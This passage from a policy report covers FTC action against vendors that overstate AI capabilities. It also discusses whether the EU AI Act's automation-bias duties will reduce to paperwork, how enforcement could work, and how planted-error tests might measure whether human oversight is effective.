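Deployers can also be victims of false assurances. According to Mondaq, the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 against companies that had allegedly exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, and many of the most recent concern claims made to other businesses. Vendors must have evidence for such claims even when the customer is a sophisticated company. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. The ban on deception and orders against particular companies are binding, but enforcement usually comes after buyers have relied on the claim. A buyer that keeps a written record of the vendor's figures and its own test results will be better placed to complain.

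### Whether legal duties become paperwork

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the AI Act's duty on automation bias as a duty to send a notice. A warning in the manual would cost almost nothing, but reminders to verify did not reduce errors in the flight simulator experiments. The duty also falls on the vendor, although the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty and that the measures must work, but the Act does not plainly require either.

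Enforcement would be hard because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful reviewer can also be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine how quickly reviewers approved decisions. Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. If a hiring tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the result may count as unfair under a vendor's rule of thumb while the employer judges the process fair.

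They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the expense on every high-risk system. The expense would be modest for the benefits office, where four rounds of planted errors take 11 caseworker-days a year. An authority could reasonably ask for such results wherever a system handles many similar cases and the errors are clear, such as a wrong income in a letter. It could not reasonably ask for them for a judge's decisions or for many choices between job candidates.

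The strongest evidence that the duties work would be less harm, meaning fewer wrong refusals or missed illnesses. Earlier signs would be that deployers catch a larger share of planted errors, stop systems faster and suspend them more often because of their own monitoring. More policies, training certificates and logs would not count, because an organisation can produce them all without catching any more errors.

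The Act's staggered dates make it possible to look for this evidence. Some private deployers will have to comply from December 2027, while public authorities with similar, unchanged systems may have until August 2030. Researchers could plant the same errors in both groups before and after the first date. The comparison would be imperfect because the groups differ in other ways. But if catch rates rose no faster among the deployers already under the rules, the paperwork objection would be hard to rebut.
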